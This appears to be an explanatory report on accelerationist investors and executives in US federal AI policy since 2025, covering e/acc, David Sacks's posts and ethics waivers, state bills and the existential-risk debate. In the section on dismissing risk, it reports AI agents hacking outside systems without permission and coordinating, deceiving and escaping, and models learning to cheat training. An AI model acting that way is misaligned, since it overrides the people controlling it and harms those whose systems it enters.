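# Accelerationist investors and executives in US federal AI policy since 2025

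## Who are the accelerationists, and what was in dispute in January 2025?

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), an accelerationist believes that companies should build and spread AI faster, with few legal limits. The word fits a number of venture investors, founders and executives in the American technology industry, though many never use it to describe themselves. Since January 2025, several of them have held federal posts or advised President Donald Trump's White House. Since then, the administration has also withdrawn former President Joe Biden's main AI order, tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws and, in 2026, partly turned back towards testing AI models before release.

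Accelerationists and their critics disagree most sharply about existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Bills and laws usually cover catastrophic risk, a broader category that also includes mass casualties or very large damage from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model out of its developer's control. A person can dismiss the risk of extinction and still worry that a chatbot will help somebody grow a pathogen. Investors also had reasons to want light regulation that were unrelated to either kind of risk, so it is hard to tell how much of the federal policy came from their view of the danger.

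### What accelerationists have written

The current use of "accelerationist" began on Twitter. Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, recounts how a user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, in May 2022. The user was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. His label played on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much of the research into existential risk from AI.

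*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which the movement's founders put online that July, starts from physics. The founders claim that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and disperse energy, and that life does this well and intelligent life does it better. They count markets as a kind of intelligence too, since markets move resources to whoever finds a use for them. In their view, regulators work from crude models of a system too chaotic to steer, and by suppressing variety they remove what improvement depends on. The founders conclude that policy should let the market adapt and help it do so faster. They add that they have no particular loyalty to biological life, and some of them expect intelligence to leave biology behind in order to reach the stars. Even if the physics is sound, a tendency of the universe gives nobody a reason to assist it. One reader made this point in a comment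 under the text, using the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because her nutrients ought to return to the ecosystem.

Marc Andreessen gave the idea a more conventional form and a far larger audience. He had co-created Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, and later founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, with Ben Horowitz. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, defined accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". His list of "patron saints" included Beff Jezos and Nick Land, the British philosopher behind an older and darker accelerationism. Unlike e/acc, he held that machines work for people and always will. He also described a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology and listed "existential risk" among its names, along with sustainability, tech ethics and risk management.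 He wrote that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths that AI would have prevented, which he called a form of murder. This argument counts the people whom a delay would fail to save but not those whom a disaster might kill, which makes sense only if the chance of disaster is close to zero.

Andreessen had set out the political programme four months before, in June 2023, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023) reports his explanation that he aimed the essay at Washington because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived there. The essay borrows an old economists' story about Prohibition, in which Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it wicked, and bootleggers wanted the ban because they made a fortune from illegal sales. In AI, he wrote, the Baptists are the people who believe in existential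 risk, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from rules that keep new competitors out. Economists call this outcome regulatory capture, in which established firms use regulation to protect themselves. Andreessen complains that the bootleggers always win, even where the Baptists are right.

Andreessen's remedy had five parts. Large AI companies should build as fast as they can but get no protection from competition, and startups should get neither obstacles nor subsidies. Open-source AI, which anyone may download and alter, should face no regulatory barriers. Governments should work with companies to use AI to defend against criminals and disease, and the whole country should work to beat China. The last two proposals would require an active government. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, in his notes on Andreessen's essay, suspected that Andreessen welcomes government when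 it funds people like him and objects only when it regulates. Jacobs also pointed out that Andreessen questions the motives of anyone whose salary depends on AI fears but never mentions his own stake in AI's success. Both sides can be suspected of self-interest, so that suspicion doesn't show which side is right about the risk.

### Three positions under one name

People who oppose AI safety rules do so from at least three starting points, and commentators often run them together.

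Some accelerationists think existential risk is near zero. Andreessen calls the idea that AI might decide to kill people a category error, since software is not alive and wants nothing. A participant in *What is up with e/acc*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, says much of the movement considers a rogue AI vanishingly unlikely, or at least unlikely enough that the lives saved outnumber the expected deaths. The second argument depends on the probability of extinction, so someone who accepts it should change sides if their estimate rises far enough. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction means eight million expected deaths, not counting later generations.

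Others accept that AI is dangerous but think regulation would make the danger worse. Andreessen takes this view of misuse. In the full text of his June 2023 essay on a16z's website, he agrees without reservation that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. But he argues that AI is mathematics and code, which anyone can copy, so a ban would require something like a world government monitoring every computer. He would rather enforce the criminal law and give defenders better AI. The e/acc founders add that central control breaks down when the people at the top are corrupt or badly informed. Someone who puts the odds of catastrophe at ten per cent could find these arguments convincing. Their weak point is the move from regulation to a ban, because the need for a world government is a fair objection to outlawing AI but hardly applies to a rule that makes a handful of companies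 file a report.

Another group mainly wants fewer rules. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to technology startups, which they call "Little Tech". They complained of investigations into cryptocurrency firms, pressure on banks to drop disfavoured founders, blocked acquisitions, defence procurement that favours incumbents, and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains (gains on investments not yet sold). AI gets one line in that list, and extinction never comes up. a16z's *AI for Startups*, a joint statement with Microsoft, is milder. It recommends "responsible market-based approaches", including open-source AI, as the way to combine innovation with safety. People could sign such a text without holding any view about rogue AI, and a rule with a generous exemption for startups might satisfy its signatories.

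Andreessen has argued from all three positions within thirteen months, so a person's opposition to a safety rule is, on its own, poor evidence that they do not believe the risk is real.

### The rules in dispute

Nearly every rule at issue concerned frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. The legal texts of 2023 use the term "dual-use" models, and *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*, by the law firm Paul Weiss, treats "frontier AI" as the everyday name for the same thing. Lawmakers cannot easily measure capability, so several bills instead set a threshold for the computation used in training, at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). By public estimates, no model had crossed that threshold when the rules first appeared.

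*Executive Order 14110*, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, opens with AI's "promise and peril". The first perils it names are fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weakened competition and threats to national security. It mentions loss of human control only in its technical definitions, which cover models that could evade oversight by deception. The part that mattered most to AI developers was a reporting requirement based on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president make demands of industry for national defence. Developers of models above a set threshold had to tell the Commerce Department what they were training, how they protected it from theft, and the results of their red-team tests, in which people deliberately attack a model to see what dangerous help it will give.

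In September 2024 the department proposed making this a standing rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) presented the quarterly reports as a way to assess capabilities that matter for defence. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the rule would apply to anyone who planned, within six months, to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or to own a computing cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the model threshold in about twelve days. These thresholds excluded practically every startup. The proposal also gave the government no power to stop a release, and the department had not made it final when Biden left office.

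Testing by the government itself was voluntary. According to Brownstein's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, the order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, to write guidelines for safe development and benchmarks for auditing what AI can do. The department created the AI Safety Institute within that agency; it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, agreed to give the institute access to new models before release, though no law required them to.

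California came closer to a binding rule. State senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that neglected these duties if its model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, saying it judged models by their size and cost and might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

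Investors had a better case against SB 1047 than against the federal reports. Few startups would ever spend $100 million on a single training run, but many build on open models that a larger company, such as Meta, has trained and released for free. The bill allowed for the fact that a developer cannot shut down copies on other people's machines. Even so, a company that feared lawsuits over what strangers did with its model might stop publishing, and startups would lose the models they build on. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill on those grounds. So did OpenAI, Google and Meta, which contradicts the claim that incumbents seek regulation, at least in this case. Each side also included people of different parties and beliefs. Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it. Musk was by then Trump's best-known supporter in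 the industry and had warned for years that AI might end humanity.

The veto protected developers only in California. Congress had passed no general law on frontier models, so a company that had defeated a bill in California could face a similar one in New York the next year. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, can prevent this. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court held that the Federal Meat Inspection Act displaced a California rule requiring slaughterhouses to kill immediately any pig that could not walk. The act allows such pigs to wait for an inspector and forbids states to add requirements of their own. Federal law can also set a minimum and let states be stricter, which lawyers call floor preemption. For example, an employer in a state whose minimum wage is higher than the federal one must pay the higher wage.

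### How the 2024 campaign brought investors to Trump

Andreessen Horowitz entered politics in December 2023, when Horowitz announced that the firm would give money to "techno-optimist" candidates. Karpf (2024) calculated in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* that by July 2024 the firm had put nearly $50 million into political committees. Most of it went to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main campaign fund, which spent $10 million against one Democrat, Katie Porter of California. Karpf is hostile to the firm, but where the money went indicates that the firm's main aim at this stage was friendlier treatment of cryptocurrency.

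David Sacks, a venture investor and podcast host, held a fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco in June 2024. Andreessen and Horowitz published their agenda on 5 July, promising to back or oppose politicians of either party based only on how they treated startups. Eight days later a gunman shot at Trump during a rally, and Musk endorsed Trump. On 16 July, in *Trump Vs. Biden*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) compared the candidates on cryptocurrency, AI and the taxation of startups, and said they had chosen Trump. They had already told their staff that they would donate to Trump's side, according to Disconnect's *Silicon Valley’s dangerous plan for a second Trump term*, an account by a critic of the industry.

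The dates suggest that the investors did not buy the end of Biden's AI order. Trump promised to cancel it at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, half a year before Sacks's fundraiser, and tied the promise to a ban on using AI to censor Americans. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the pledge, saying the order held back innovation and forced left-wing ideas on the technology. Neither reason depends on a view about extinction. The investors supported a position Trump already held with money, a fuller set of arguments and people ready to take office. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back. The order that replaced it (Federal Register, 2025) assigns three White House advisers to review everything done under Biden's order. One of them holds the newly created post of Special Advisor for AI and Crypto.

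## Which investors and executives took federal AI jobs?

Two of the three advisers who were to review Biden's AI measures came from the technology industry, and the third was the national security adviser. David Sacks, a former chief operating officer of the payments company PayPal, had founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. He became Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, or "AI and crypto czar" in the press. Michael Kratsios came from Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and took over the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). He had been the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term.

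Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz until late 2024, joined them as senior policy adviser on AI. In *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, Constantin (2026) credited him with shaping the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. She reported that he would leave at the end of June 2026 to start an AI policy institution outside government.

Scott Kupor and Emil Michael had similar careers but took jobs less closely related to AI policy. Kupor, formerly managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, runs the Office of Personnel Management, which sets employment rules for the civil service. Michael, once a senior executive at Uber, oversees research and technology at the Defense Department. Both gained a role in AI policy in October 2026 as vice chairs of Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,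 2026).

Elon Musk owned an AI company, xAI, and was closer to Trump than any of the others, but unlike them he spent his months in government cutting staff and spending through the Department of Government Efficiency. His White House career "ended in acrimony after less than six months", according to a profile of Sacks on LexisNexis. He had also warned about extinction, so he was not an accelerationist about risk.

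| Person | Earlier firm | Federal post | Dates | Formal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Craft Ventures | Special Advisor for AI and Crypto | January 2025 to March 2026 | Advised the president; helped lead the review of Biden's AI measures |
| David Sacks | Craft Ventures | Co-chair, President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) | Since January 2025 | Recommendations only |
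| Sriram Krishnan | Andreessen Horowitz | Senior White House policy adviser on AI | January 2025 to June 2026 | Advice and drafting |
| Michael Kratsios | Scale AI | Director of OSTP; PCAST co-chair | Since March 2025 | Coordinates science and technology policy across agencies |
| Scott Kupor | Andreessen Horowitz | Director, Office of Personnel Management | Since July 2025 | Sets civil service employment rules |
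| Emil Michael | Uber | Under secretary of defense for research and engineering | Since May 2025 | Directs military research and technology |
| Elon Musk | xAI, Tesla, SpaceX | White House adviser on government efficiency | January to May 2025 | Advice on cuts; no charge of AI policy |

Only Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios worked on AI policy from day to day, and none of them could bind an AI company on his own authority. They drafted texts, brought agencies together and advised the president, who signed the texts. Kratsios and Michael were still in their posts on 12 November 2026, when both attended a meeting of the task force, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Shorouk News.

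### The 130-day limit

Sacks did not have to leave Craft Ventures because he served as a special government employee, a temporary official who may keep private work and serve at most 130 days a year. When Trump chose him in December 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that he would not have to sell his assets or disclose them publicly, but would have to stay out of decisions that affected his own interests.

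A year has about 250 working days, so the 130-day limit allows roughly two and a half days a week. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and seven colleagues in Congress asked Sacks how many days he had worked. In their letter, which Warren's office published, they noted that only his special status allowed Craft to keep paying him. His 130th day would have been 29 May if he had worked every calendar day since the inauguration, or 25 July if he had worked every business day. According to MEXC's *US 'Crypto Czar' David Sacks Denies Overdue Term Amid Warren Review* (2025), 167 working days had passed between the inauguration and the letter, so he would have needed at least 37 of them off to stay within the limit. His spokesperson denied that he had exceeded it.

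The two sides may have been applying different tests. According to *Democrats in Congress Call Foul on Status of Trump's Crypto Czar*, any day on which the employee does some work counts towards the 130, but agencies have often relied on a good-faith estimate, made at the start, of how long they would need the employee. A Sunday spent on White House business uses up a day under the first method but doesn't change the estimate used in the second.

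Sacks gave up the adviser's post on 26 March 2026, fourteen months after the inauguration. He told Bloomberg he had "used up" his time, DL News reported, and The Daily Signal noted that his days had not been consecutive. Over fourteen months, 130 days averages a little more than two days a week. That would be a light schedule for someone The Verge, in a passage reposted by the Institute for Family Studies, called a key architect of the White House's AI policy. However, the legal limit applies to any 365-day period, so he could have worked more than 130 days over the fourteen months without breaching it. Confirming whether he stayed within the limit would require a log of the days he worked.

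An adviser with no official status may face less scrutiny. In a summary of a reform bill, Warren's office complains that the investor Carl Icahn advised Trump in his first term without counting as a government employee. Sacks, as a special government employee, was at least subject to the criminal conflict-of-interest law, which is why he needed waivers.

### What the waivers allowed

That law forbids officials to take part in government matters that would affect their finances. Officials usually comply by selling the asset or recusing themselves, but recusal from everything that affected AI and crypto companies would have kept an adviser on AI and crypto from doing most of the job. The law also lets a superior waive the ban in writing after finding that the financial interest is too small to affect the integrity of the official's work.

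David Warrington, the White House counsel, signed the first waiver on 5 March 2025. According to The Lever, it covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". In ethics law, such matters affect a whole class of companies without naming any, so they include a rule for all crypto exchanges but not a contract with one exchange or a lawsuit against it. This wording let Sacks help write policy for an industry in which he had money, but did not let him decide a case about one of his own companies. A second waiver covered his AI holdings. *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* dates it to June 2025, though other accounts give March or July.

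Whether a financial interest is too small to matter depends on how it is measured. The crypto waiver put Sacks's stake in Craft's portfolio at less than 3.8 per cent of his total assets and gave no dollar amounts. For someone with a billion dollars, 3.8 per cent is $38 million. Kathleen Clark, who teaches government ethics at Washington University, objected to this use of percentages. She told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2025), that the waivers were a sham and worked "like a presidential pardon in advance". In the spring of 2025, when the Senate was about to vote on a digital currency bill called the GENIUS Act, a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee complained that Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public, which left outsiders unable to check the waiver's facts.

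By then, Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto investments, at least $85 million of it his own, according to *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025). The Daily Hodl (2025), citing the waiver, reported that he had also begun selling his interests in about 90 venture funds because they might one day invest in crypto. These sales count in his favour, since someone who took the job to profit from friendlier crypto rules would be unlikely to sell his Bitcoin first. But NPR found that although he had sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, he had kept more than 400 investments linked to AI.

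The New York Times published the fullest investigation of David Sacks, *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends*, on 30 November 2025. It counts 708 technology investments in his financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI that his policies could help directly or indirectly. It also reports that he gave industry friends remarkable access to the White House, and that his work to remove obstacles for AI companies put Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, in a position to gain as much as $200 billion in new sales.

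Sacks replied on X that five reporters had set out to find a conflict of interest and that he had "debunked in detail" each accusation they put to him, according to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict of*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he was grateful to have Sacks, and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce also praised him. Both men run companies that sell AI, so their support is weak evidence against the charge that Sacks was helping his industry.

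The figure of 449 counts stakes of any size, and by 2025 a great many software companies could claim some tie to AI. Even so, Sacks plainly stood to gain if AI companies in general became more valuable. It is much harder to tell whether that motivated him, because an investor who sincerely thinks regulation is harmful would give the same advice as one who only wants his shares to rise. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by a group that campaigns against corporate influence on government, accuses him of steering AI policy to the industry's benefit, but a sincere accelerationist could do that too.

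Congress may soon get better evidence because Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. The Democrats who questioned Sacks in 2025 were in the minority and could not issue subpoenas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists ties between the White House and industry among the subjects that lawmakers have promised to examine.

### What Sacks kept after March 2026

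According to AIP's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, Sacks had been co-chair of PCAST since 23 January 2025. The council is a panel of outside volunteers who advise the president. In March 2026 he left his other post, Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, and remained co-chair, though news reports described him as moving to PCAST. The arrangement is a little odd, because the order that set up the council gives its two chairs to the president's science adviser and the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, as Zeitzer (2026) explains in *White House Announces New Members of President's Council on Science and Technology*.

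Sacks gave up his place on the White House staff and his official role in preparing orders and coordinating agencies. As a council co-chair, he could only make recommendations, but he presented the change as a gain in scope because they could now cover "an expanded range of technology topics" beyond AI. He also no longer faced the limit on days worked that had applied to him as an adviser.

The day before he stepped down, Trump had named the council's first thirteen members. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) confirms that Marc Andreessen is one of them. The others, with the organisations they are best known for, are:

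- from AI, software and chips, Sergey Brin (Google), Safra Catz and Larry Ellison (Oracle), Michael Dell (Dell), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta);
- from investment and cryptocurrency, Fred Ehrsam (Coinbase and the crypto fund Paradigm) and David Friedberg, who hosts the podcast *All-In* with Sacks;
- from nuclear energy, Jacob DeWitte (Oklo) and Bob Mumgaard (Commonwealth Fusion Systems);
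- from physics, John Martinis of the University of California, a Nobel laureate.

*White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) noted that university scientists were nearly absent. The list also included neither Musk nor anyone from OpenAI or Anthropic, the companies whose leaders talk most about catastrophe. Brin, Zuckerberg and Huang run or helped to found companies with much to gain or lose from AI rules, but their seats on the council don't show what they think of the risk. The council may have up to 24 members, and the White House promised more appointments.

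The council as a whole has played a modest part. It was due to meet on 6 November 2026, with advice to the Super Intelligence Force on the agenda, but the administration postponed the meeting to 13 November. Technology shares had fallen sharply the day before, and the White House gave no reason for the delay, according to CNA's *Trump administration delays meeting of high-profile tech panel*.

Individual members have influence that does not come from the council. When Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November during a scandal, Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the company's directors to reinstate him, and they did so eleven days later. Sacks also seems to have kept his influence with Trump. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called him a top Trump adviser on AI in September 2026, six months after he left the White House staff.

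In October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the task force and serve as AI czar. According to The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton*, he has spent most of his career as a corporate lawyer and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, in Trump's first term. A venture investor was AI czar before him. Sacks was still co-chair of the council in early November.

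### Officials who disagreed

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, did not share Sacks's outlook. He joined OSTP in April 2025 and drafted much of the Action Plan before leaving in August. He had opposed California's SB 1047, but in October 2024 he also published a proposal with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who considers an AI catastrophe likely. They wanted frontier developers to disclose what their unreleased models can do, publish their reasons for thinking those models safe, and protect employees who report dangers. Ball is closer to people who take the risk seriously but distrust most of the laws proposed to reduce it than he is to accelerationists.

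The New York Times reported that some of Sacks's AI recommendations ran counter to national security advice and alarmed others in the White House. An official can object on those grounds without having any opinion about rogue AI. Outside government, AlterNet names Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, as one of Sacks's most outspoken critics on the right, so the investors did not speak for all of Trump's coalition.

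## Why do they dismiss existential risk?

The accelerationists in and around the White House have given several reasons for setting existential risk aside, and only some of them concern how likely a catastrophe is. Two of the others are that companies exaggerate the danger because fear helps their business, and that a licensing agency would end up censoring AI. Both complaints could be right even if the danger were large, since the first is about how companies behave and the second is about a drawback of one remedy.

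None of these investors and executives seems to have published a probability of existential catastrophe from AI. Andreessen's reasoning implies one close to zero. Sacks has called the fears hyped and short of evidence, which is consistent with a risk of one in a hundred or one in a million, though those estimates should lead to different policies. On a May 2025 episode of *All-In*, one speaker gave China about a 30 per cent chance of winning the AI race and put the existential risk lower than that.

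### Machines that want nothing

Andreessen bases his charge of a category error on evolution. He contrasts AI with animals, which billions of years of natural selection shaped to compete for survival, in a passage of his essay quoted in AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023). In the same essay, Andreessen (2023) wrote that people own and control AI "like any other technology". Fortune (2023) highlighted his claim that a machine will no more come alive than a toaster will.

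He has a point about the films. Screenwriters give machines hatred and ambition to drive the plot, and nothing in the mathematics of a neural network requires it to want to survive.

But most people who worry about losing control of AI don't expect it to hate anyone. Developers now sell agents, programs that take a goal from a person and choose their own steps towards it, such as running code or sending messages. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more access, more money and no interruptions, so an agent that is good at choosing steps may seek those things without wanting anything in the way an animal does. Training can also produce some of the behaviour that Andreessen attributes to evolution. Developers repeatedly adjust a model towards whatever scores well, and if cheating scores well, the model may learn to cheat.

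Software doesn't need to be alive to escape its maker's control. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that he meant to spread quietly through the early internet. A flaw made it copy itself far too often, and it disabled thousands of computers. Andreessen's remark about ownership doesn't address such cases, since Morris knew the program was his and still couldn't stop it.

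In *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, one of the sharper replies, fellow venture investor Point Nine complains that Andreessen psychoanalyses the people who voice concerns and spends only one sentence, full of questionable assumptions, on the danger itself. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, offers a more telling reply because he accepts much of what Andreessen assumes. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, describes AI systems as "internally hollow", with no innate preferences or motivations of their own. But he also calls controlling something more capable than all of humanity a greater challenge than any that people have faced.

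Suleyman may be wrong about how hard control will be, but his two beliefs are consistent, so Andreessen's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise. Andreessen's argument does bear on the probability of catastrophe, because it rules out the scenario in which a machine wakes up and turns on its makers. But it barely affects the more common worry, that capable agents will pursue badly chosen goals.

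### Many companies and no runaway model

Sacks made a better argument in a post on X on 9 August 2025. The "Doomers", he wrote, had expected a rapid takeoff, in which one model reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human ability at every kind of task), improves itself and leaves every competitor behind. He countered that the best models were clustering around similar test scores, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that their models were developing different strengths, some in coding and others in mathematics (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*).

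Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes the rest of Sacks' argument. He counted five American companies competing at the frontier. He expected open-source models to provide 80 to 90 per cent of the capability at 10 to 20 per cent of the cost, and startups to build specialised products on top of the general models, so that no single superintelligence would take all the value. He also thought people were still clearly in charge. He said AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, and a business had to supply context, prompt them heavily, check the output and repeat the process to get much out of them.

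Evidence could overturn these claims, and Sacks acknowledged that the situation could change. By August 2025 the evidence did count against the scenario in which a single laboratory suddenly pulls away from the rest, but it was much weaker evidence about systems that nobody had built yet. Krishnan drew a similarly broad conclusion after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users that summer. He wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively proven wrong, though one underwhelming release is weak evidence about the next five years.

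Competition may not last, either. Axios noted that Google came to dominate a search industry that already looked well established. One company could likewise come to dominate the crowded AI market of 2025 by 2030.

Even lasting competition would mainly protect people from a monopolist. It would do less to protect them from a system that its own developer can't control, and it may make one more likely. For illustration, if each of five companies had an independent 2 per cent chance of building such a system, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 10 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵). Each company also has a reason to cut its testing short if a rival is about to release something better. And developers can't recall an open-source model once they've published it, so any dangerous abilities spread along with the useful ones.

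Sacks could reply that rivalry helps with containment, and this is the most promising part of his case. If several companies have models of similar strength, those that work as intended can help detect and stop one that doesn't.

But it depends on the defenders noticing in time and on their models not sharing the rogue's flaw. Companies train their models in broadly similar ways, so a shared flaw is quite possible.

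Sacks's claim that models don't choose their own objectives has held up worst. In 2026, swarms of AI agents hacked into outside systems without permission, and Suleyman wrote in Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO* that they had managed to coordinate, deceive and escape. The claim may still be literally true, since people had set the agents' tasks. But Sacks had offered it as a reason to think that humans were in control, and an agent that pursues a permitted goal by forbidden means is out of control in the sense that matters. None of this came close to causing extinction, though it does show that several competing companies can each have trouble controlling their agents.

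### The fear of a government AI

Sacks worries more about what officials might do with AI. He called this danger "Orwellian" in a 2025 conversation with Andreessen and Horowitz, which *Replay 2025* republished (Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues, 2026). In June 2026 he responded to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the government to take stakes in AI companies. He warned that conservatives, who already fear a digital currency run by the central bank, should fear a "central government AI" even more, because it would have greater power over information and behaviour (Fortune, 2026). He predicted much worse results than the limits on social media during the COVID pandemic.

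By November he had a step-by-step forecast in which Congress would create a federal department of AI and require it to approve every frontier model. Officials would send each company notes on its model, and the company couldn't release the model until it had dealt with them. The notes would start to cover "disinformation", and the department would end up deciding what AI may say.

This is a serious argument, and it doesn't depend on a scientific breakthrough. Governments already press private companies over speech. Controlling a chatbot that answers millions of questions a day would be more discreet than deleting posts, since users would never see the answers withheld from them. The department Sacks described was also a real proposal. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan that month, had campaigned for a cabinet-level agency with power to inspect laboratories, block releases and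 order a shutdown.

However, Sacks only infers that safety testing would lead to censorship, and lawmakers can guard against that. They could limit the regulator to named dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and let companies appeal its decisions. Senators from both parties were already negotiating a bill that would let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court, according to Reuters reporting cited by Freedom Bunker.

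Officials can also misuse such power without a new department. On 12 June 2026 Trump's Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it cut off everyone. The company says it got about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics. Sacks defended the administration the next day. Someone who fears arbitrary control over AI releases had good reason to object, though Sacks might say that national security is different from speech.

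Kratsios raised a related objection when he told the United Nations Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Like Sacks's forecast, this objection concerns the drawbacks of a remedy and does not address how likely a catastrophe is, since a world could have both censored chatbots and uncontrollable ones.

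Sacks's forecast is also hard to reconcile with his earlier optimism. In August 2025 he called AGI overhyped, but fifteen months later he said that the new censorship would be "infinitely more powerful because we're talking about superintelligence". If superintelligence is near enough to make a government dangerous, it also raises the question of whether that government could control it.

### Regulatory capture and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

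In October 2025 Sacks applied Andreessen's story about bootleggers to Anthropic, accusing the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts the accusation and firmly sides with Sacks. Vance had already warned in Paris about incumbents who ask for safety rules. In June 2025 Jensen Huang of Nvidia made the point more personal, saying that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei has denied ever saying so.

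Anthropic answers that the laws it has supported exempt smaller developers. For example, it endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and that law's heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei has added that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so it would gain nothing by harming them.

That answer works well for a law that requires large companies to file reports. It works less well for an approval system like the one Sacks attacked in August 2026. That proposal was modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision, and Sacks named Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as its backers. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and said that models would wait in line for their tests and China would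 win. An established company could keep selling its current model during the wait, while a newcomer might have nothing to sell.

Jeremy Kahn replied in Fortune that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Sacks could fairly respond that aircraft makers release a new model every several years and AI companies every few months, so delay hurts AI companies more. Both arguments are about how much regulation harms an industry, and even serious harm might be justified if the risk were large enough.

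Amodei went further on 30 November 2026 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asked for mandatory safety tests, government authority to prevent training and releases, and a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. According to Freedom Bunker, he also disclosed that worries about security and alignment had led Anthropic to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. A speed limit would bind the leading companies first, including Anthropic, which suggests that he isn't proposing it to keep Anthropic ahead. The delay is weaker evidence of his sincerity, since security problems might have forced it anyway. Sacks replied that the capture "could not be more obvious" and that Anthropic's lobbyists were pushing for something quite different from Amodei's high-minded words. Comparing the lobbyists' drafts with the essay would test that accusation.

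In November 2025, Sacks accused the wider safety movement of manufacturing public distrust of AI through a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. She traces much of their money, more than $1 billion in total, to a few donors linked to effective altruism. The largest by far was Open Philanthropy, the organisation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. As evidence that this "propaganda money" had worked, Sacks cited a survey in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI more beneficial than harmful, against 39 per cent of Americans.

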